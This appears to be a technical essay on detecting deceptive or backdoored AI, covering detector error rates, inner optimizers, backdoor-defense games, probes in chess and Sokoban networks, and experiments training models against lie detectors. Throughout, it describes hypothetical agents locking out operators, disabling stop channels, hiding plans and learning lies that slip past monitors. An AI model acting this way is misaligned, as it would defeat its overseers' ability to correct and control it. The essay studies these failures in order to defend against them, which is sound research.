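Detectors have to check so many outputs that even small error rates matter. Suppose the server agent produces a million outputs, ten of which are attempts to lock out its operators. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 10,000 harmless outputs. Even if it catches all ten lockout attempts, only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

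Whether this is acceptable depends on what the developers do with a flag. Developers filtering a million training examples can discard the flagged ones and lose only 1% of the data. But if each flag shuts down an agent, the agent will hardly ever run.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified information in the records of AI agents at work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and with a false alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At a 1% rate, it caught only 18.9%. AUROC doesn't show this drop because it averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce too many alarms to be useful.

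Limiting false alarms to 100 in a million outputs would require a rate of 0.01%, which most benchmarks are too small to measure. Keenan and colleagues tested their language model detectors on 313 normal prompts. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on those prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%, at 95% confidence. A detector with a perfect AUROC on a test of that size could therefore still raise more than 9,000 false alarms in a million outputs.

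### Planted behaviors and worst cases

A detector with a high AUROC can also do badly in the worst case. If a test set contains 100 equally common kinds of lockout, and a detector ranks 99 of them above every normal output and the last one below every normal output, its AUROC is 0.99. But an agent that uses only the last kind will never trigger an alarm unless the detector also flags every normal output. If the agent's objective or training favors failures that go undetected, the last kind may be the one that occurs in deployment.

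Test sets also contain only the anomalies that researchers know how to produce. Erik Jenner points out that developers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might misbehave for the first time when it gets the chance. Thousands of training examples may give the planted behavior a clear signature that first-time misbehavior would lack. He suggests using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. On the quirky models alone, every activation detector has so far failed on at least some tasks.

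Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack the test cases they need, because they can rarely be confident that a model is being strategically deceptive and not just wrong or following instructions. Most experiments avoid this problem by telling the model to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on instructed deception and leaves open whether its findings apply to a model that deceives people for its own reasons. It also suggests that probes may detect something that tends to accompany deception, such as greater uncertainty in the model's computation, rather than deception itself. Such a probe could do very well on instructed lies and miss a lie that the model tells with complete confidence.

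A worst-case guarantee would require an argument that every mechanism that could cause a lockout pushes the detector's score above the threshold. No such argument can hold for activation detectors in general, because on the population task Llama clearly used a different rule and its activations hardly changed. Keenan and colleagues' theory for their method comes closer to such an argument, but it assumes that harmful and normal behavior depend on largely separate weights, and they have checked that assumption directly only in a toy model.

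## Do the guarantees reach an optimizer inside the model?

A proof that the server agent behaves acceptably on every input wouldn't establish that its objective is acceptable. The operators could rely on it to halt, but they still wouldn't know why it does. The agent might be an inner optimizer whose objective is to control as many servers as possible.

### What a guarantee about outputs leaves open

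An agent might rank its possible actions by how much control each would give it, but have a last layer that replaces any action that would resist the operators with a harmless one. Its outputs would then be acceptable on every input, although its objective wouldn't be. Because the agent can affect the world only through its outputs, a proof that all of them are acceptable would still guarantee that it never locks the operators out, however much control that would give it. A narrower proof that the agent halts whenever it receives a stop command wouldn't rule out the agent disabling the channel that carries the command.

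The proof applies only to the current network. If the developers later retrain the agent to make it faster, and this happens to weaken the filter in the last layer, the agent will start to act on an objective it had all along. Developers who knew the objective would have had reason to expect this.

A clean test record doesn't limit a model's objective or its outputs on untested inputs. A million halts show only that the filter worked on those million inputs. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the inner objective from the "behavioral objective", which is what an observer would infer from complete knowledge of a system's behavior. Even something that isn't an optimizer, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioral objective. A proof about every output limits the behavioral objective on all inputs, while tests only sample it on familiar ones. The training loss has no further influence once training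 ends. Hubinger and colleagues expect an inner optimizer to keep pursuing its inner objective on unfamiliar inputs, because its search computes each output from that objective.

### A dangerous failure needs trained machinery

Christiano gives an argument that, if correct, would make a bad optimizer easier to find. Locking out the operators takes skill, since the agent has to understand the permission system and anticipate what people will do. The network got all its skill from gradient descent, which only builds what improves performance on the training data, so a part that did nothing in training can't be skilled. A dangerous failure must therefore use parts that were active in training, under conditions that make them do something harmful. Christiano adds that the network must, in some sense, already be testing for those conditions during training. The RSA trigger fits, because the agent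 checks every training input for the factors and finds none.

If he is right, researchers can study the network on its actual training data instead of analyzing it in the abstract. He illustrates this with aliens who simulate human evolution to obtain mathematicians. The humans they extract solve every problem faithfully. If the aliens could read minds, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they believe they will die otherwise. This motive is present in the humans' heads during every test, though no test of behavior would reveal it.

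Shah first took the argument to assume that a network can't behave intelligently outside its training distribution. Christiano answered that the network's skilled parts may work well outside that distribution, and that he claimed only that they must also do something during training. Shah accepted the clarification. Christiano calls the discussion extremely subtle.

A failure that combines familiar skills in a new way is a harder test for the argument. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans build computers, which is completely new in evolutionary terms, with brains that evolved for other purposes. The server agent might likewise have changed permissions, scheduled jobs and predicted when operators would log in, each thousands of times in training, but never have scheduled a job that revokes the operators' permissions just before they log in. Christiano's argument still holds, since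 every part of this plan comes from training, but a researcher who examined each skill on training data would find nothing wrong. An agent with 100 such skills has 161,700 possible combinations of three and about 75 million of five.

Researchers could avoid checking all the combinations by studying whatever chooses among them. If the agent has a planner, training also exercised that planner and its criterion for ranking plans. That criterion would show which of the 75 million combinations to worry about. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to look for the objective, though it doesn't show that the network stores one in a form that people can find.

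### Betrayal for the usual reason

If a betrayal uses the same parts of the model as honest work, a detector can't catch it just by watching for parts that were previously idle. ARC accepts this and hopes that the variation in outputs will still come from different mechanisms in the two cases. Its example is a model that predicts videos but wants to maximize the number of paperclips. In training, the model concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. Its predictions vary because its beliefs about each video vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion, and its predictions now vary because of its strategy.

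Matolcsi doubts that the mechanism changes in the relevant sense. He argues that a scheming model always does whatever best serves its long-term power, so it betrays people for the same reason it used to behave well. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" will make the detector raise too many alarms about harmless novelty, and a broad one will count the betrayal as normal. He accepts that there may be a workable definition between the two, but says he never understood why ARC thinks there has to be one. The model may also have carried out small acts of subversion during training that nobody noticed, in which case the betrayal isn't new.

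ARC's test seems to answer the first part of this objection, because it flags a new case if even one explanation fits the trusted cases but not the new one. "The model reports what it believes" explains the trusted cases but not the betrayal, so the test should flag the betrayal even though "the model does whatever gains it power" explains both.

The hidden subversion is harder to address. Suppose the owner requires an explanation to account for 99.8% of the trusted cases, and the model has secretly distorted its answers in 0.1% of them. The honest explanation accounts for the other 99.9%, so the test keeps it and catches the betrayal. If the model distorted 0.3% of its answers, the honest explanation would account for only 99.7%, and the test would discard it. The remaining explanations may then all include strategic answers, so the betrayal could go undetected. Matolcsi thinks it is probably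 impossible to collect a training set that is both diverse enough and free of such behavior. Even with clean data, the test needs an explanation that separates the decision to be honest from everything else the network does.

### More time, more information, and learning inside the model

The server agent that had never come across the idea of replacement was a hard case because new information could make it deceptive. Hubinger notes that more time to think could do the same. A proof about every input covers new information that arrives as input. It covers extra thinking time only if it holds for every number of steps the agent might run, because an agent that passes its activations through the same layers ten times may reach a different answer than it would after three passes.

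Another hard case is an agent that runs its own learning process. Suppose the server agent meets an unfamiliar database, studies the logs, and works out a new policy for managing it. Its developers may have verified that the agent wants to serve the operators, but they haven't verified the new policy. Christiano's argument has a gap here too, because training is no longer the only source of skill. Hubinger describes the problem as "forwarding" the guarantee from the training process to the learning process inside the model. A deceptive agent could exploit this gap by searching in a way that tends to produce policies that share its objective.

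A guarantee about outputs is more reliable in this case than one about the objective. If the policy acts only through the agent, a proof that covers every output also covers the policy's actions. But if the agent saves the policy as a program that runs on another machine, the proof covers only the act of writing the program, and the developers need a way to judge whether the program is acceptable.

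Hubinger's counterexample to the safety of minimal circuits shows how a reassuring property of the outer system can fail to carry over to an optimizer inside it. A minimal circuit is the smallest network of logic gates that does a task well enough. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether such a circuit might contain a "daemon", a goal-directed process that might predict well only because good predictors survive. One reason to hope it wouldn't was that a deceptive agent uses computation to check whether it is still in training, which an honest agent doesn't need to do. If this made the smallest circuit always honest, developers could prevent deception by penalizing computation.

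Hubinger makes two assumptions. The first is that for some collection of tasks, such as classifying an image with the help of a supplied training set, the smallest circuit that does well enough on average works by searching for a good policy and then running it. The second is that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy. He then merges the tasks into a single one that begins by choosing one of the *N* originals at random. If *Vᵢ*(*π*) is the score of a circuit *π* on task *i*, its score on the merged task is

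*V*(*π*) = (*V*₁(*π*) + *V*₂(*π*) + … + *V*ₙ(*π*)) / *N*, where the sum runs over all *N* tasks

This is the circuit's average over the collection, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the merged task is the one that searches. On at least one input, it will find and run a deceptive policy. Hubinger points out that the circuit is, in a way, solving the problem as well as it can, but the fastest way to search for a policy doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. He leaves open how to get a minimal circuit to search only for minimal circuits.

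The result depends entirely on the assumptions. A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that the circuit searches. The proof shows only that the question has the same answer for a collection of tasks as for a single task, not what that answer is. Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have one built in. Hubinger replied that built-in policies take up more room with every task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. To use made-up figures, if each built-in policy took 1,000 gates and a learner took a million, the learner would be smaller for more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter still suspected that a combination of very good heuristics would be smaller than either. Hubinger concludes that a penalty on computation can't be a complete solution, though it might be part of one.

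### Reading the objective, or training without one

Hubinger also sketches two ways to deal with the objective directly. One starts from the conjecture that the most competitive models are coherent optimizers, with a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective. Developers would build the network with a separate module for each and reward it during training for keeping them separate. They would then inspect the network to confirm the separation, for example by checking that all its knowledge of the world is in the world model. If the modules are separate, the overseer needs to check that the objective is acceptable, but the other two modules only have to be value-neutral, meaning they don't favor one set of values over another. Hubinger suggests testing for neutrality with impact measures, which other researchers developed to detect when an action makes some goals easier to achieve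 than others.

The alternative is to train a network that only predicts and has no objective to check. Developers would inspect it to confirm that it hasn't learned to optimize anything, and a person would use the same tools to study what it has learned and decide what to do. Hubinger's main concern is that a person working this way may not keep up with an AI that acts on its own.

A commenter doubted that a very accurate predictor could avoid optimization. To predict Apple's share price on the day it unveils a new phone, a model might have to work out whether the company's engineers could have solved some technical problem, and it might do that by searching for a solution. Another reader suggested that a model could search in this way and still be passive towards the world. That seems plausible, but the inspectors could then no longer approve the model just by showing that it contains no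 search. They would have to establish what each search is for, which brings back much of the difficulty of checking an objective.

Even if the developers could extract only the world model, it might show them which differences between training and deployment the agent can detect. They could then use the agent only where it can't tell the two apart, and the bound based on the number of tests would apply again.

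Shah objected to how these plans divide up a mind. He guessed that there are many ways to be intelligent that don't separate neatly into a world model, a search and an objective. He was happy for researchers to study systems with these parts for insight, but worried about using the division in an actual plan. Hubinger replied that the division was a fairly minor part of his proposal, and Shah dropped the comment from his newsletter because he couldn't say clearly what bothered him. Experiments on game-playing networks have since given his doubt more support.

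### Finding search in networks that play games

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in one pass, so any looking ahead has to happen inside it. From 900,000 puzzles, the team kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. They then looked for traces of the third move in the winning sequence, which Leela would play after the opponent's reply to its first.

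Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board. The team changed a detail of the position, such as adding a piece, ran the network on the altered board, and copied one square's activations from that run into a run on the original board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

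They also found a single entry in an attention head that helps carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 entries in the same head. A simple probe predicted the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

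This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these positions and uses what it finds. It doesn't show that Leela is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one, because their definition requires a search through several options and the experiments followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a lot between positions.

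Researchers have got further with much smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learn by reinforcement and are given no planning algorithm. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network with 1.29 million parameters and reports that its hidden states contain a plan. The plan predicts the network's moves, and editing the plan changes them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find representations of the agent's future behavior and its effects on the level. Interventions based on these representations redirected the agent significantly more often than random vectors did. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers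 much of how such a network builds and stores its plan.

Using probes, researchers got the core of one of these agents' networks to work on levels far larger than any in its training, which fits Christiano's view that trained machinery can be competent in unfamiliar situations. The network also improves its plan with each internal step, and sometimes delays an irreversible move to gain more steps. This is a harmless example of Hubinger's point about time, since the agent's behavior depends on how long it has been computing.

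Finding a search, however, doesn't tell researchers what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but later layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles that Leela solves, although the effects were somewhat smaller.

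The later layers seem to favor safe play, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice. To test this, the team used ordinary positions to compute an activation shift that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, then applied it in a late layer. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same shift, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

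It is hard to say what Leela's objective is in these positions. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The training process doesn't explain the errors either, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. An overseer who found the look-ahead and the win estimate and took them to be the search and the objective would have predicted the correct move in nearly all of these puzzles, and each of those predictions would have been wrong. This supports Shah's doubt, though the team did its causal experiments on only one network.

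The server agent could have the opposite arrangement, in which a search finds a harmful plan and later layers suppress it. As with the filter in its last layer, its outputs would be acceptable as long as the suppression lasted. Sandmann and colleagues mention a similar concern about abilities that a model has but doesn't show. They also cite work on language models, some of it from 2026, in which late layers override a correct answer that researchers can decode from earlier layers, for instance to agree with the user.

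None of these experiments comes close to establishing a bound on behavior. They measure average effects, mostly on positions that the researchers chose because looking ahead was likely to matter. Jenner and colleagues say that other attention heads may also carry information back from future moves, and that they have no precise account of how the look-ahead works. A bound would have to cover every such route in every position, as well as what the later layers do to the result. Even the claim that Leela always plays a winning line once it has found one is false, because 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles end in a checkmate that Leela found but did not play.

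## Do the methods hold when training works against them?

Nobody trained Leela or the Sokoban networks to evade the researchers who later inspected them. Developers lose that advantage when they use relaxed adversarial training, because the overseer's estimate of the risk becomes part of the loss. They also lose it with mechanistic anomaly detection if they retrain the model whenever the detector flags an output.

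Three pressures can then make either method less reliable. Gradient descent can overfit to the penalty, lowering it through whatever change to the weights is easiest. In the server agent, that change might leave the plan for a lockout intact but make it harder to read. Repeated selection has a similar effect, because developers who keep the models that pass a check and rework the rest will tend to end up with whatever problems the check misses. Both can happen even if no model knows about the check. The third pressure is deliberate concealment, in which an agent that understands what its developers look for arranges its computation so that they don't find it.

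### Weeding out the failures people understand

In his discussion of transparency, Christiano warns about a selection effect. Developers who understand how a model might fail can write training examples to correct the failure, but after many rounds they may have removed exactly the failures they can understand and left the others. Suppose an agent has 100 flaws and the developers' tools reveal 90 of them. After training removes those 90, the tools detect no flaws, even though ten remain.

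Christiano would train on such findings only if he had great faith in the tools. If developers have any doubts, he thinks they should treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, not just correct the model and carry on.

A commenter on Hubinger's post raised the same worry about the penalty itself. Adding the overseer's verdict to the loss trains a model to look acceptable to the overseer. Developers hope the model will do this by being acceptable. If it only looks acceptable, they have made its bad behavior harder to detect and have, in effect, trained it to deceive them.

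Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns, but replied that the penalty only has to work on the models that come before a deceptive one. Those models aren't trying to trick anyone, so the developers face only ordinary overfitting, which he thinks they can solve.

The reply works only if the overseer can recognize plans to get around the operators before the agent learns to make them. Otherwise, the penalty comes too late. Hubinger's answer to the recursion problem has the same weakness, since training must never reach a version that could fool the overseer. Overfitting alone could also make the penalty fail. If making a plan harder to read lowers the penalty, gradient descent could produce an agent with an unreadable plan, even if no earlier version tried to hide anything.

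### Keeping only the models that pass

Developers can keep the check out of the loss by training a model first and checking it afterwards. Suppose they train 1,000 candidate versions of the server agent, of which 100 are bad. The check passes all 900 good candidates and misses 5% of the bad ones, so 905 candidates pass and five of those are bad. The share of bad models among those that pass is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055

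or about 0.6%, down from 10%.

This figure holds only if the developers throw away the 95 bad candidates that failed. Suppose they instead keep training each one until it passes. If 50 become good and the other 45 pass while still bad, those 45 and the 5 bad models that passed at first make up 5% of the 1,000 models that now pass. If none become good, all 100 bad models pass, just as they would without the check.

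*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same argument from a much worse starting point, where only 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers try ideas at random and discard every model that fails, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead include the test in the loss, the chance probably stays near 10%, provided a small change to the weights is enough to get a misaligned model past the test. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the post acknowledges that its estimate for training on the test is a guess about what gradient descent would do.

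The post also gives an everyday example. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". Bob announces the question in advance on a poster, so the first person to answer correctly may have looked it up.

Drawing fresh candidates has its own problem, which a commenter pointed out. The training ideas may not succeed or fail independently, because alignment might be easy enough for many of them to work or so hard that almost none do. Suppose the developers of the server agent think it equally likely that 90% of their candidates are good, as before, or that every candidate is bad. A model that passes on the first try then has about a 6% chance of being bad. Now suppose that three candidates fail and the fourth passes. The probability of that sequence is

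- 0.095³ × 0.905 ≈ 0.0008 if 90% of candidates are good
- 0.95³ × 0.05 ≈ 0.043 if all of them are bad

The sequence is about 55 times more likely if every candidate is bad, so the model that passed has about a 98% chance of being bad. Developers who retrain until a model passes should therefore count the earlier failures as evidence about the model they keep.

Real developers also use earlier scores, rather than chance, to decide what to try next, and this is a step towards training on the check. The post accepts this but says overfitting to such a check is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to the loss. It also accepts that a weak check helps little if aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

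A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to strictly separating measures for training from measures for checking. Ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment, and the reply argues that some of these are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back for checking. That seems right, but developers lose some of their ability to measure whatever they train on.

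### A game against someone who hides the trigger

Researchers can't easily experiment on a model that has learned on its own to conceal its mechanism, because they would first have to know they had one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a mathematical stand-in, in which an attacker plants a backdoor knowing exactly how the defender will look for it. As in mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives, not find it beforehand.

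The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, such as "halt" or "don't halt", and a tolerance *ε*:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from some known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It has to differ from *f* on the trigger, but a random input may have at most a probability *ε* of revealing any difference.
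4. The defender receives either *f* with a new random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to determine which.

The defender has a complete description of the function it receives and can run it on any number of random inputs. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time.

Defense would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker could take two functions that differ only on some rare input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. A random trigger removes this symmetry. The trigger must also be drawn after the attacker chooses *f*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had a special case at *x*\* and create *f*\* by deleting it.

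How small *ε* has to be depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the class of all rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*, otherwise 0" has VC dimension 1. For any single number, some rules answer 0 and others answer 1, but given two different numbers, no rule answers 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger.

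If the class has VC dimension *d* and the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*dε*))

where Θ(*dε*) means *dε* up to a constant factor. The defender can be almost sure of winning if *ε* is far below 1/*d*, but can do no better than guess if *ε* is far above it.

The defender can win by relearning the function from its own answers. The defender runs the function on about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs, trains a fresh model on the results, and uses that model to predict the answer on the input in question. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which *f* and *f*\* differ, so most fresh models learn only the original behavior. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's answer.

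The sample must also contain many more than *d* inputs to be large enough to learn from, and the threshold follows from this requirement. With a VC dimension of one billion and an *ε* of one in a trillion, each sample would contain about 200 billion inputs. Using the constants in the proof, the defender's chance of losing would then be at most about 1.5%.

### Defenses that run in reasonable time

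The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient algorithm. They prove that an efficient defense exists if *ε* is small enough and the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, with high probability and to any accuracy short of perfection. The defender can use that algorithm to train the fresh models. The converse fails in a standard theoretical model of computation, where they construct a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

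Decision trees show how a defender can do better by examining the mechanism. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, follows a branch according to the bit's value, and stops at a leaf that contains the output. With uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many bits the tree read before it stopped.

To see why, suppose that each tree has 1,000 leaves and that the backdoored tree's answer differs from the original's on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger leads to one leaf in each tree, and the trees also give different answers on every other input that leads to those two leaves. Such inputs can be this rare only if the two paths together contain at least 60 questions, so at least one path contains 30 or more. In the original tree, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking a path that long. The long path is therefore almost certainly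 in the backdoored tree, and the defender can flag any input that takes such a path there.

Other mechanisms are harder to interpret. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a much simpler one on only one input, a row of 1s followed by a 0. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that looked for unusual signals at individual gates would not flag that one input. The detector might work if it first rewrote the formula in a more revealing form.

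No efficient defense exists for general circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically. Cryptographers have built such a scrambler from well-studied assumptions.

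In the proof, a secret key determines the right answer to every input. The backdoored circuit contains an altered key that works everywhere except at the trigger, where the circuit gives the wrong answer. Without the original key, the right answer at the trigger looks like a coin flip, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with the original key could work out the right answer and compare it with the circuit's.

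### What carries over to trained networks

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the attacker in this game to the training process. The original function corresponds to an agent that always obeys stop commands, the backdoored function to an agent that obeys them only while it appears to be in training, and the trigger to a sign that training is over.

Detecting a backdoor's trigger when it arrives is a realistic task, since developers can monitor an agent while it runs. Checking a model for backdoors in advance can be hopeless, because cryptographers have shown how to plant one that nobody could feasibly detect from the network's weights alone.

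A small *ε* is realistic too. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, and ARC assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion. If the deceptive agent differed from the obedient one on a fraction of inputs much larger than 1/*d*, training would often encounter the difference and correct it. A deceptive agent that survives training should therefore be in the range where a defender with unlimited computing time can win.

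A deceptive agent would misbehave on inputs that its own reasoning picks out, rather than on a random trigger. The fresh models in the winning strategy might also become deceptive, because they are trained in much the same way as the original, and the vote could then support the betrayal. Other ways of looking for a more normal version of the agent have the same weakness if training tends to favor deceptive agents. Christiano and colleagues put more hope in defenses that examine the mechanism, like the one for decision trees, but they have few examples.

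Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the exact construction from the circuit proof, but it could easily produce a network that is obscure in a looser sense, as most networks still are to the people who study them. Unlike the defender in the game, developers have a record of the entire training process. Like the secret key, that record might make the trigger easy to recognize. ARC's plan to build explanations during training relies on this record, but nobody has proved a version of the theorem in which the defender has one. ARC suggests studying a game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

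### Experiments on training against a monitor

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has called training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the outcome of such training depends heavily on the details. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then used it to help label training data. The simulated labelers valued a truthful answer at 1 point, an undetected lie at 2 points, and a detected lie at −1.

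The best policy was therefore to lie only when the detector would miss the lie. If a model can't predict which lies the detector will miss, and the detector catches a share *t* of all lies, lying earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points on average. This is less than telling the truth earns whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies.

The team compared two training methods. GRPO has the model generate several answers to each question and reinforces those that score best, so the model can learn by trial and error. DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows three of the trained models.

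| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With a detector that catches 57% of lies, indiscriminate lying would earn only about 0.3 points, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The second model lied anyway, so it must have learned which lies the detector misses. Overfitting and the opportunity to explore were enough to produce this behavior, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model meant to trick anyone. The result weakens Hubinger's hope that developers can treat overfitting as a routine problem.

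With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. They doubt that developers of the largest models would accept such a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models uses increasingly weak penalties. Their starting model had already learned to be honest, which may have helped.

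The detector in this experiment always read the activations of the original model, even when it judged answers from the trained one. So the lies got past it because of their wording, and the experiment didn't test whether a model would learn to hide a lie in its own activations. Many of these lies still scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

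In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to recognize false claims and judge the model's attempts to retract or correct them, then used the judgments as rewards. They deliberately had the reward probes read only a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations, though it could still have learned wording that misled the probes.

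The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. The rest came from corrections, mostly from the effect of inserting them while the model was still writing. Training hadn't made the reward probes useless, since the team could still use them on the new model to choose its best correction out of 32.

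Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested what happens to monitors that developers keep out of training. They used DPO to train Gemma 3 1B to write fewer toxic replies, with preference pairs chosen by a text classifier, one probe or ten probes. They then measured the AUROC of probes not used in training and of new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Source of the training signal | Toxic replies (23% before training) | Held-out probes | New probes |
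|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, the probes did worst after training that hadn't used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's preferences favors preserving the distinction that the probe relies on. The evidence is thin because they trained each model only once, and the three trained models differed by at most four toxic replies on 100 prompts.

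Their other experiment is closer to Hubinger's penalty, because gradient descent could lower the probe's score by directly changing the activations that the probe reads. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. With the penalty, the probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without it, while new probes scored 0.957 to 0.973. This looks like mild overfitting, since the penalty slightly weakened the probes used in training but left most of the toxicity, which new probes could still detect.

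Fitting a new probe requires labeled examples of the bad behavior, which are easy to get for toxicity but not for a lockout that nobody has seen. Without such examples, refitting can make the probe worse. In one comparison from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, an old probe and a refitted one were both perfect on new compliant cases, but on the non-compliant ones the old probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A developer with only compliant cases could not have told which probe to trust.

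The monitor's design also matters. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that simple probes became unreliable under reinforcement learning, while probes that use attention or take the highest score across a text stayed reliable. Activation monitors can still fail when someone deliberately optimizes against them.

A held-out monitor is useful only if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the monitor used in training. One proposed test is to collect several methods for detecting misalignment, train a model against one of them, and measure how much worse the others become at catching the remaining misbehavior. Even a monitor that does well on this test stays independent only as long as developers don't use it to make training decisions. If they retrain the server agent each time the held-out monitor raises an alarm, they are selecting for agents that get past that monitor too.
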